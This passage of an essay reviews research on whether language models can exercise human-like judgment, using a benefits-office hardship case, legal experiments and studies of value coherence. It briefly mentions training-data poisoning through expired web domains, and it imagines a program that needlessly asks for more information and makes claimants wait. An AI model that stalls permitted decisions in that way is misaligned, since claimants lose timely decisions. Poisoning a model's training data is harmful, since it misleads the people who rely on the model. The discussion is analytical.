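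They also object that almost all the papers used scenarios already stripped down to the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. The hardship case has the same flaw, since it lays out the wages, the brother and the five months of silence in a few sentences. In a real office, the brother might be mentioned once, in the record of a phone call about something else. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues address this ability to notice what counts in *Discerning What Matters*. The benchmark MoReBench scores models on their reasoning as well as their conclusions.

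Only three papers (4%) tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, which is a serious gap in testing judgment. The hardship file does not show what the claimant has left each month after rent and food, and many good officers would refuse to decide until they knew. A test that accepts only "waive" or "recover" gives no marks to an officer who asks for that information.

### Six models and the news

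In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how models reach verdicts, as well as how often those verdicts match human ones. They chose news outlets because NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had already classified them by published criteria such as accuracy and openness about ownership. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, read the homepages of 2,286 outlets and labelled each outlet reliable or unreliable without being given a definition of "reliable".

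The models matched NewsGuard's verdict on 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. They also wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets more often than other outlets. The researchers suspect that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, which leads the models to reject legitimate conservative journalism that shares some of the vocabulary.

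In another test, the models saw only an outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78. GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, so it had apparently gained almost nothing from reading the page.

In a smaller comparison with people, fifty adults in Rome with no training in checking sources chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at six Italian news sites, and judged each one. A chain of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, the agents caught every unreliable outlet but rejected many reliable ones, while the people did about as well as chance. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also gave weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people paid more attention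 to tone and writing style.

Loru and colleagues infer that the models may rely on word associations and prior statistics instead of reasoning in context or applying standards. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. The web-address test is good evidence for part of this, because it shows that models can agree with experts without assessing the page. But a fact-checker who recognises a newspaper's name also starts with a view of it, and reputation is relevant to reliability.

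The researchers' other evidence about mechanism is weaker. They asked each model for keywords explaining its verdicts, but those keywords may not reflect what produced the verdicts. They also attribute people's ranking of accuracy first to probable deliberation, but attribute the same ranking by the agents to patterns learned in training. The people's near-random verdicts give little sign of successful deliberation, though the whole session took 15 to 20 minutes, which is not long to judge six unfamiliar websites.

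### Seven differences between people and models

Walter Quattrociocchi, who worked on the news study, also co-wrote the December 2025 paper that likens text generation to a random walk. That paper names a "fault line" between people and models for each of its seven stages of judgment. A difference in how people and models decide is not by itself a reason to think that one decides worse, so the last column of the table adds a failure that each difference might cause on hardship files.

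| Fault line | The contrast Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social contact, models from text | The model takes a bitter joke in her letter literally |
| Parsing | People take in a situation, models cut text into tokens | Spelling mistakes change the verdict |
| Experience | People use memory and an intuitive grasp of other minds, models use statistical associations | The model overlooks that she never received the letter asking about her pay |
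| Motivation | People have emotions and goals, models have none of their own | The model treats skipped meals like a cancelled holiday |
| Causality | People reason about causes, models about correlations | The model cannot separate hardship that repayment would cause from hardship she already has |
| Metacognition | People can suspend judgment, models must produce an output | The model decides a file that has a page missing |
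| Value | People's judgments express who they are and carry real stakes, models only predict text | Nothing that a set of files would reveal |

Most of these claims can be tested. The metacognitive claim is also weaker than it sounds. A model must produce some output, but that output can be a request for the missing page. Researchers have seldom studied whether models make that request when they should. The claim about value is different because it concerns what a verdict means to whoever gives it, and it belongs with questions about moral agency.

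The paper argues that better results would not answer its objection, because epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, and larger models will not escape it. This is a sensible warning to users, who may stop checking when they receive a finished answer. But as an argument that models cannot judge, it has the same weakness as the manager's argument in the benefits office, because no record of good verdicts could count against it.

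### When a different mechanism matters

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a system lacks real competence if its strategy differs substantially from the human one, however well it performs. In their example, a program that looks up sums in an enormous table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Competence requires a general, flexible method, but not one that people use. So a difference in mechanism counts against competence only when it predicts failure on new cases.

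They cite work on small networks that learned a form of clock arithmetic. Researchers who looked inside found that a network had developed a general method, but that memorised answers kept interfering with it until later in training. This is evidence against the view that training can only produce stored associations, although clock arithmetic is very different from judging exceptional hardship.

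The clock-arithmetic network is also an example of failure despite competence. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability. In one dispute over complicated nested sentences, people seemed to beat language models, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. Models may also fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can write out their reasoning. RIET Lab gave twelve leading models a benchmark on applying moral principles, and its follow-up experiments suggested that output format and framing accounted for a large share of the low scores. The news study may have a similar problem, since a homepage often does not show how an outlet corrects its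 errors, and NewsGuard's raters knew what they were looking for.

An enthusiast could abuse this defence by blaming every failure on the wording of the question, which would protect the machine from evidence just as the manager protects the human. Testers can check the defence by supplying the missing help and seeing whether the failure disappears. As in any fair test, they should decide beforehand what help to allow and give the officers the same help.

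One could object that judgment is not like addition, since a right verdict reached in the wrong way is not good judgment. Haas and colleagues would agree that the basis of a verdict matters. But they require that the verdict rest on relevant considerations, and a decider could meet that requirement without working as a human brain does. We can also check from outside, at least in part, whether a decider meets it, by changing the considerations and seeing whether the verdict changes accordingly.

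The theory that models go by word associations can be tested with two new versions of the hardship file. In the first, the brother recovered in March and has gone back to work, but the claimant's letter still uses "carer" and "struggling" as often as before. In the second, her letter says nothing about illness or care, but a note of a phone call records that she sleeps at her brother's flat because he cannot be alone at night. A program that relies on words associated with waived debts will treat the first version much like the original and the second more harshly. A program that weighs her circumstances should be harsher in the first version but not in the second. Neither program's decision should change if the letter arrives on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday.

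The news study suggests that models distrust honest newspapers that sound like dishonest ones. For the same reason, they may distrust an honest claimant who writes "I swear I never knew" if many dishonest claimants have written the same thing.

A proper test would need several dozen such files, newly written so that no model could have been trained on them. The office would run each version through the program perhaps 20 times, because the same file can produce different verdicts and a fall from 14 waivers to 13 would mean nothing. Separate groups of officers would judge the different versions, since anyone who saw two of them would spot the change. If the program's verdicts changed with the vocabulary while the officers' changed with the facts, the office would have good evidence that the program lacks something needed to judge hardship. If the officers also missed the phone note, the office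 would have to ask how many real claimants had lost their waivers in the same way.

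## Interpreting rules and facts under uncertainty

An officer who misses the phone note about the brother has failed at interpretation, which means deciding what a rule means for this case and which facts bear on it. The two parts depend on each other. Officers need some idea of what "exceptional hardship" covers to see that nights at a brother's flat matter, and they often work out what the phrase covers by meeting a claimant who may or may not fit it. Deciding how much the brother should count against the five months of silence is a separate task, which requires comparing values.

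### Kant's regress

Kant's argument that rules cannot do this work alone comes from his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). It has five steps:

1. To apply a rule to a case, a person has to tell whether the case falls under it.
2. Suppose that telling this always meant consulting a further rule.
3. The person would have to apply the further rule too, which would take another rule, and so on without end.
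4. People do manage to apply rules.
5. So at some point they apply a rule without consulting another one.

The benefits office might issue guidance that hardship is exceptional when repayment would leave a claimant unable to meet "essential costs". The officer would then have to decide whether bus fares to the brother's flat are essential. A memo on travel costs might cover the bus fares, but the officer would still have to decide how to apply some phrase in the memo.

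The regress argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that applying rules takes some ability other than consulting rules. It does not show what that ability is or who can have it. A vending machine accepts a pound coin without consulting a rule for recognising coins, because its parts let through only objects of the right size and weight. Similarly, a computer's processor carries out an instruction without looking up how to do so. So even a program that runs entirely on explicit rules avoids the regress.

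Such a program has a different weakness. Somebody must first turn "exceptional hardship" into conditions the program can check, such as an income below a certain figure, and whoever chooses those conditions does most of the interpreting. The program then applies them even to claimants whose circumstances the programmer did not foresee.

Nobody writes such conditions for a language model. Training adjusts it on a vast number of examples, and Kant thought that examples sharpen judgment, which he considered a talent that can be practised but not taught. A model could still be described as nothing but rules, since every layer performs fixed arithmetic, but those rules are about numbers and none of them refers to hardship.

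A follower of Kant can give the better reply that a judge must understand a response as right or wrong, not just respond correctly, and that a vending machine understands nothing. Language models may not understand anything either, but that is a separate premise, which the regress does not support.

### Words with unsettled edges

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He held that deduction cannot decide the debatable cases, so a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

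Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard, replied that even the core depends on purpose. His example was a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep out memorials. In the benefits office, a claimant who would lose her home is in the core of "exceptional hardship", one who would have to postpone a holiday is outside the term, and the carer with irregular wages is in the penumbra.

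Lawyers also distinguish rules, which specify in advance what counts as compliance, from standards, which leave compliance to be judged according to the circumstances. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, while "exceptional hardship" and "reasonable" are standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) used the "reasonable" standard to compare 26 language models with 500 people on 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering to make repairs. About half of the people gave the reasonable figure and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model gave the reasonable figure 20 times.

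The models' answers differed statistically from people's but often fell within the range of people's answers. They also varied less, and some models occasionally treated a standard as a fixed rule. The models tended to favour the government and companies more than people did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number with no reasoning, so the study measures something like a first impression. The questions also left out details that affect the answer, such as whether a pipe has burst, which changes how much notice is reasonable.

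The lack of variation matters because disagreement among people suggests that a question is open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026) gives a clear example from the marking of Thai bar-exam essays. The marking scheme did not cover answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks, and a third gave them 1 or 2. Of 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none matched the third examiner. If an office asked several models for second opinions on the carer's file, it could easily mistake their agreement for proof that only one reading was reasonable.

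### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. It concerned an appeal in an international war-crimes case, and its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent.

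Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited. The summary concludes that judging may require "a distinctly human form of judgment", which is more than an experiment on one model can show.

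For their next study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used GPT-5 and a problem that 61 federal judges had already faced. After a car accident, a court must decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applies. In Wyoming, a rule tells the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a standard tells it to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. The eight versions of the problem varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each decider reached the result that the researchers counted as legally correct:

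| Decider | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Not all language models, therefore, strictly follow the law. The low scores are also hard to interpret. A program that always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, so it would score 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The judges may have done something similar. Spamann and Klerman, who designed the original experiment, report in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023) that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule. Their summary was public two years before GPT-5 came out, so the problem may have been in GPT-5's training data.

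*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that sympathy made no significant difference to either the judges or GPT-5 this time. That weakens any general claim from the war-crimes appeal that human judges temper the law with sympathy.

### Whether strictness is good judgment

Posner suspects that strictness is a weakness. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran have argued that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result.

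The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because even if experienced judges are better than students overall, not every difference between them is an improvement. For example, experienced drivers are better than learners even though they check their mirrors less often.

The judges' departures from the law in these experiments are also poor examples of wisdom. In the war-crimes appeal, the researchers chose details about the defendant that were irrelevant to the legal question. Being kinder to an appealing defendant corrects no injustice in the law, and an unappealing defendant with the same case does worse. In South Dakota, the judges may have been using the discretion that a standard allows, since someone could sincerely think the place of the accident is the most significant connection. But they may also have been following habit, because place of accident was the prevailing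 American rule until the 1960s. They also made mistakes in Wyoming, where the rule left them no such discretion.

Hart's rule against vehicles in the park suggests a better experiment. An ambulance needs to cross the park to reach a man having a heart attack, and a charming motorist wants to take a short cut. A good judge lets the ambulance through and stops the motorist. A rigid judge stops both, and an easily charmed one may let both through. Neither of Posner's experiments included a case like the ambulance, where there is a good reason to depart from the rule, so neither could distinguish good judgment from susceptibility to charm.

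*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where following a rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, people balanced the two considerations, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

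This is better evidence than Posner's that the models lacked something a judge needs. But the result may be partly due to obedience, since a model told to "follow the law" might take that to mean that nothing else matters, which a person seldom would.

Other studies suggest that models are not always so strict. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), researchers had models play jurors with particular backgrounds and beliefs in controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors tended to keep their first impressions, and ideology and affinity influenced their decisions. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that impressive credentials swayed five models much less than they sway people, but that the models showed a stronger virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. The strictness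 in Posner's experiments may therefore be partly due to the task and the role the models played.

Applying the rule strictly would do less harm in the hardship case than in the war-crimes appeal, because the hardship rule requires the officer to consider the claimant's circumstances. An officer who ignored the brother would be misapplying the law. The greater danger is that a program would treat the standard as a fixed rule. If it had learned in training to classify caring for a relative as an ordinary burden, it might refuse every carer, and the refusals would look principled because they were consistent.

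### The trampoline case

In May 2024 a US federal appeals court had to decide whether an insurance company must defend James Snell against a claim over an injured child. Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. In a separate opinion published with the Eleventh Circuit (2024) ruling, Judge Kevin Newsom describes spending "hours and hours (and hours)" on whether the installation was landscaping before he thought to try ChatGPT. He proposes that judges looking for the ordinary meaning of words should consider whether language models might help.

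The court did not decide whether Snell's work was landscaping. On his insurance application, he had denied doing any "recreational or playground equipment construction or erection", and under Alabama law the application is part of the policy, which was enough to decide the case against him. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that the AI programs' answers suggested the work was landscaping, but it was wrong to add that the human judges "believe otherwise".

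Newsom's idea has some appeal because models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Critics reply that a model's answer is poor evidence of how people use a word. Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT* quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor there, on the "mistaken assumption" that a chatbot is "a lookup engine for American English". The later stages of training also shaped the answers Newsom received. Corpus linguists, who study word use by searching large collections of real texts, object that a chatbot gives a conclusion without the examples behind it, whereas anyone can inspect the passages in a corpus and repeat the count.

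A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* warned about tampering, citing research by Google computer scientists that found someone could plant false material in training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the hope that models will make the search for ordinary meaning more objective. They argue that the method still depends on discretionary decisions, such as which model to use and what to ask it, and "Is a trampoline landscaping?" may get a different answer from "What is landscaping?"

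These are good reasons not to use a chatbot as a survey of American English. They don't show that a model cannot interpret an insurance policy, because Newsom used the programs more like dictionaries than like judges. The decisive step in Snell's case was noticing that his application made the meaning of "landscaping" irrelevant. A program asked only about the word could not have noticed this. Newsom says this was not always obvious to him either.

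### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested whether six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could identify what matters in twelve moral scenarios from earlier research. The models had to list the relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and identify what further information would help. Lay people did the same, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. Four models did better than the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

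In a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios without morally loaded language and mixed in irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers. Three models did worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. The other three models and the philosophers did about as well as lay people.

The differences were modest. The researchers' estimates imply that an assessor would prefer the features listed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model on this task, to those listed by a lay person about 41% of the time. In the first experiment, the figure for GPT-4o, the strongest, was 58%.

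The comparison also favoured people. For each scenario, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers and the best of three from philosophers, but they used each model's first answer. That makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. The new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from irrelevant detail. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of the same scenario, identical except for the irrelevant detail added to one.

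Kilov and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The result is a good reason to test current models on cluttered files, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### Testing interpretation on the hardship files

An office could test a program, and should test its officers the same way, by checking whether their verdicts stay the same when a case is reworded and change when a relevant fact changes, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether they ask questions when they need to.

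Rewording the claimant's letter without changing any facts should not change the verdict. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts through simple rewording, though the models had outscored people on standard ethics questions. But a stable verdict can still be bad. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes research in which GPT-5 recommended breaking a contract 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time on the same facts. Every model had correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would become profitable.

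A change in a relevant fact, such as the brother's recovery, should move the verdict in the right direction. The testers can also change the rule. If they replace "exceptional hardship" with "hardship", a program that applies the rule's wording should grant waivers more often. If it grants them at the same rate, it is probably responding to the overall impression the file gives rather than to the wording.

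Confidence is easiest to check on facts that later come to light, such as whether the claimant ever received the office's letter about her pay. If a program gives 50 such findings a confidence of 80%, about 40 should be right. If only 30 are, the program is overconfident. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct finding and 0 for a wrong one. A program that assigns 80% confidence to every finding and is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One that assigns 100% confidence with the same accuracy scores 0.20, which is worse. But a program can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, without being able to tell one claimant from another. If 80% of claimants received their letters, it could do this by assigning 80% to every file.

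The meaning of "exceptional" has no such answer key. The office could instead have the program estimate what share of good officers would waive the debt, then compare that estimate with what a group of them decides. The office should not treat agreement between repeated runs as confidence, because models can give nearly uniform answers to questions that divide people.

Knowing when to ask depends on confidence. Suppose the officer's reading of the file is right with probability 0.8, a wrong verdict costs £2,400, and an inquiry that would settle the matter costs £50. Asking is worthwhile if

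(1 − probability of being right) × cost of an error > cost of the inquiry

Here the left side is 0.2 × £2,400 = £480, so the officer should ask, which saves £430 on average. The officer should decide without asking only if the reading is more than about 98% likely to be right, since £50 is roughly 2% of £2,400. Even an inquiry with a one-in-two chance of settling the matter would be worthwhile, because it would prevent an average of £240 in errors.

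The same calculation shows why overconfidence is expensive. A program that is right 80% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to its answers puts the expected cost of error at £24, so it saves the £50 but loses an average of £480. For simplicity, the calculation also gives both kinds of error the same cost, but wrongly recovering the money from a household with nothing to spare may do more harm than wrongly waiving the debt.

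Some evidence suggests that models can identify missing information. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models did this better than lay people. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Flash still outperformed lay people at this, despite being among the worst at picking out what mattered. But the models also had to reach a verdict, so the experiments did not test whether they would withhold one until they had the information they needed.

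To test whether a decider can tell when a missing fact matters, the office could prepare three versions of each file: one complete, one without the page showing the claimant's rent, and one without a page that doesn't affect the decision. A good decider would ask for the rent in the second version and decide the other two. A program that always asks for more information would do well on the second version but fail the others, making claimants wait for no reason.

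Some uncertainty will remain after the officer has made every sensible inquiry. The claimant's bank can confirm what she has left each month, but not whether that counts as exceptional hardship. The officer might ask for an official interpretation of the phrase. If nobody has given one, the officer has to decide without it.

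## Comparing values that have no common scale

Even if the officer has settled every fact in the hardship file, they still have to compare values that have no common unit. They must weigh relief for a carer against £2,400 of public money and fairness to claimants who reported their pay rises on time.

People who say that comparing values requires a human may be thinking about whether the options have a ranking at all, who gets to decide how much each consideration counts, or whether the decider weighs the considerations well.

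Options can be ranked even when the values behind them have no common unit. Nobody can convert homelessness into pounds, but any decent officer would waive a £5 debt if recovering it would make the claimant homeless. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) treats incommensurability as a relation between particular options, not between the values behind them. The same two values can produce an easy choice in one case and a very hard one in another.

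### Probabilities and payoffs

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give an economic account of the difference between prediction and judgment. A decider has to choose an action without knowing which state of the world will turn out to be the real one. Prediction supplies the probability of each state. Judgment, in their narrow sense, is the work of finding out how good or bad each action would be in each state, which they call its payoff. The decider then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

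expected payoff of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state × payoff of the action in that state)

Their example is a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent. The bank needs to know how likely fraud is, and also how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

In the hardship case, suppose a program predicts a 25% chance that repayment would cost the claimant her home. Let the loss from waiving the debt of someone who could have paid be 1, and the loss from recovering it from someone who then loses her home be k. Waiving has an expected loss of 0.75 and recovering has an expected loss of 0.25k, so the officer should waive if k is more than 3. The prediction does not determine whether losing a home is more than three times as bad as waiving the debt of someone who could have paid.

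Agrawal and colleagues argue that better prediction usually makes judgment more valuable. An office that cannot tell claimants apart treats them all the same, but once it can, it has a reason to work out what each kind of claimant should get. They also doubt that the most complex cases will always stay with people. When nobody can predict what will happen, people fall back on a default, which a machine can also apply.

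Their model assumes that only humans can exercise judgment, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so it can't support the claim that judgment is uniquely human. Their reason for the assumption was that AI had no way to work out a person's payoffs, beyond simple experiments in closed environments. They also accept that people can encode judgment in a machine. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a later model in which cognitive tools may or may not complement people's judgment.

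A system can now infer payoffs from people's choices. If good officers recover the debt when the chance of homelessness is 20% and waive it when the chance is 30%, they treat homelessness as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a mistaken waiver. Training a language model on people's ratings does something similar, though less explicitly. Where this works, finding the payoffs becomes another prediction problem, and the original reason for leaving it to people no longer applies. But the inferred payoffs also reflect the faults of the officers the system learned from.

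Wang describes another problem, which is that data on choices don't show how people made them. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have been torn until further thought produced a preference. If officers decide their hardest files more or less arbitrarily, a program that learns from those decisions may arrive at a precise value of k that none of the officers holds.

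### The small-improvement argument

The calculation also assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, which economists call completeness. Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother is a famous reason to doubt this. The student found neither option better. If the two had been equally good, a slightly greater chance of being useful in the war should have settled the matter, but it would not have.

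The same argument applies to an officer who is torn between recovering the debt and waiving it. Suppose a charity offers to pay £10 of the debt if the office recovers it.

1. Neither recovery nor waiver is better than the other.
2. Recovery with the charity's £10 is better than recovery without it, because the claimant pays less and the office gets the same amount.
3. Recovery with the £10 is still not better than waiver.
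4. If recovery and waiver were equally good, anything better than recovery would also be better than waiver.
5. So recovery and waiver are not equally good, although neither is better.

Philosophers often call options incommensurable when their values have no common scale. Ruth Chang argues that such options may still be comparable. Mozart, for example, was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one slight improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Critics reply that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes.

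Wang prefers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. One officer may weigh care a little more and another fairness, and both may be reasonable. A single officer who feels torn is then like a jury whose members disagree.

A sceptic can say that steps 1 and 3 show only that the officer cannot tell which option is better. Someone who doesn't know whether Hull or Reading has more residents still won't know after hearing that ten people have moved to Reading, but that doesn't make the two populations incommensurable.

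The usual reply is that Sartre's student could have known exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare, and still have been torn. This shows that missing facts don't always cause the difficulty. But the student could know all the facts and still be unsure how much each of them matters. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field think such choices are hard because of the values themselves. He agrees, but does not try to refute the minority.

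### From the argument to a test

Testers could turn the argument into an experiment by having a decider choose many times between each pair of three options: recovering the debt (A), waiving it (B), and recovering it with the charity's £10 (A+). Suppose the decider chooses A over B 50% of the time and A+ over A 98% of the time. If A and B are equal on a single scale, and the decider is equally reliable on every pair, the decider should also choose A+ over B about 98% of the time. A result of 95% would suggest that A and B were nearly equal, while 52% would suggest that they were not, because adding the £10 would have barely changed how often the decider chose recovering the debt over waiving it.

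But a decider that uses a common scale can still produce the result that seemed to rule one out, if it is less reliable on some pairs than on others. Suppose A and B are exactly equal on the scale and the £10 is worth 1 point. A+ and A differ only by the £10, so they are easy to compare, and the error in the judged difference has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Comparing A+ with B means weighing rent, care and fairness, which raises the standard deviation to 20 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the decider will prefer A+ to A 98% of the time, but A+ to B only 52% of the time.

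One test is to give the decider more time or better information. If the 52% comes from noise, the decider should choose A+ more often as the errors shrink, and about 84% of the time once the standard deviation for that pair falls to 1 point. If the options are incommensurable, the choices may stay split. The result would be only suggestive, since more time may not remove the source of the errors. Wang doubts that choice behaviour alone can clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

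A 50% rate does not necessarily show indifference. In a group of officers, half may be certain of A and half certain of B, so each officer needs a separate test. Language models raise a different difficulty. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that many models, when forced to choose, always pick the option in the same position, such as the first, which averages out to 50% once the testers swap the order. Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference. Allowing "neither is better" as an answer would help to check that.

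A result of 52% would not count against the decider, because it would be strange if £10 from a charity settled whether to pursue a carer for £2,400.

### Whether models' trade-offs are consistent

Mazeika and colleagues also argued that language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models grow larger and more capable. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged this with an experiment similar to the small-improvement test. They took 100 statements, mostly from Mazeika and colleagues' set of outcomes, and used seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair.

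When models compared two versions of the same statement, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. A better version should also win at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with a fixed statement, but on average only 59.5% of the seven-version series met this condition. The figure ranged from 10.1% for a model without the later stages of training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

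The standard is strict, since a single fall from 50% to 48% fails a whole series, and most series did rise overall. But incommensurability does not excuse the failures. Someone who finds A+ and B incommensurable might choose B over A+ as often as they chose it over A, but preferring A to B, A+ to A, and B to A+ is circular. Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose decisively in individual comparisons, so many of the failures were probably circular preferences.

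When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, its score rose from 41.3% to 58.6%, and its smallest version's score rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people also disagree. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text.

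In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. Five models judged which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's more likely choice in every pair, but in only 8 did the model follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a ranking most often, in 10 of its 12 sets.

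Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst wrong to ranking it as the second least bad. Averaging hid these changes, and four of the five models had tidy average rankings with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. An office that looked only at averages might think a program was principled even though a claimant's result depended on whether her file mentioned her brother before her silence.

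Wasson and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning because they measured the probabilities of the first token of each answer. Their results therefore describe how models answer without reasoning first. The order of presentation affects people's moral judgments too, although earlier research found that people's moral choices generally do fit a ranking.

Reasoning may help models agree on hard cases, but the evidence is weak. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and reasoned answers from five leading models on 100 scenarios. On the 21 scenarios where the models' instant answers disagreed, reasoning raised a measure of agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, where 1 is complete agreement, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no improvement.

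Inconsistent choices could also come from several consistent rankings, much as a jury of reasonable people can reach inconsistent majority decisions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that the choices of seven language models were too inconsistent to be explained by any single ranking with independent random errors. A statistical model in which each choice draws on one of several rankings often predicted new choices better.

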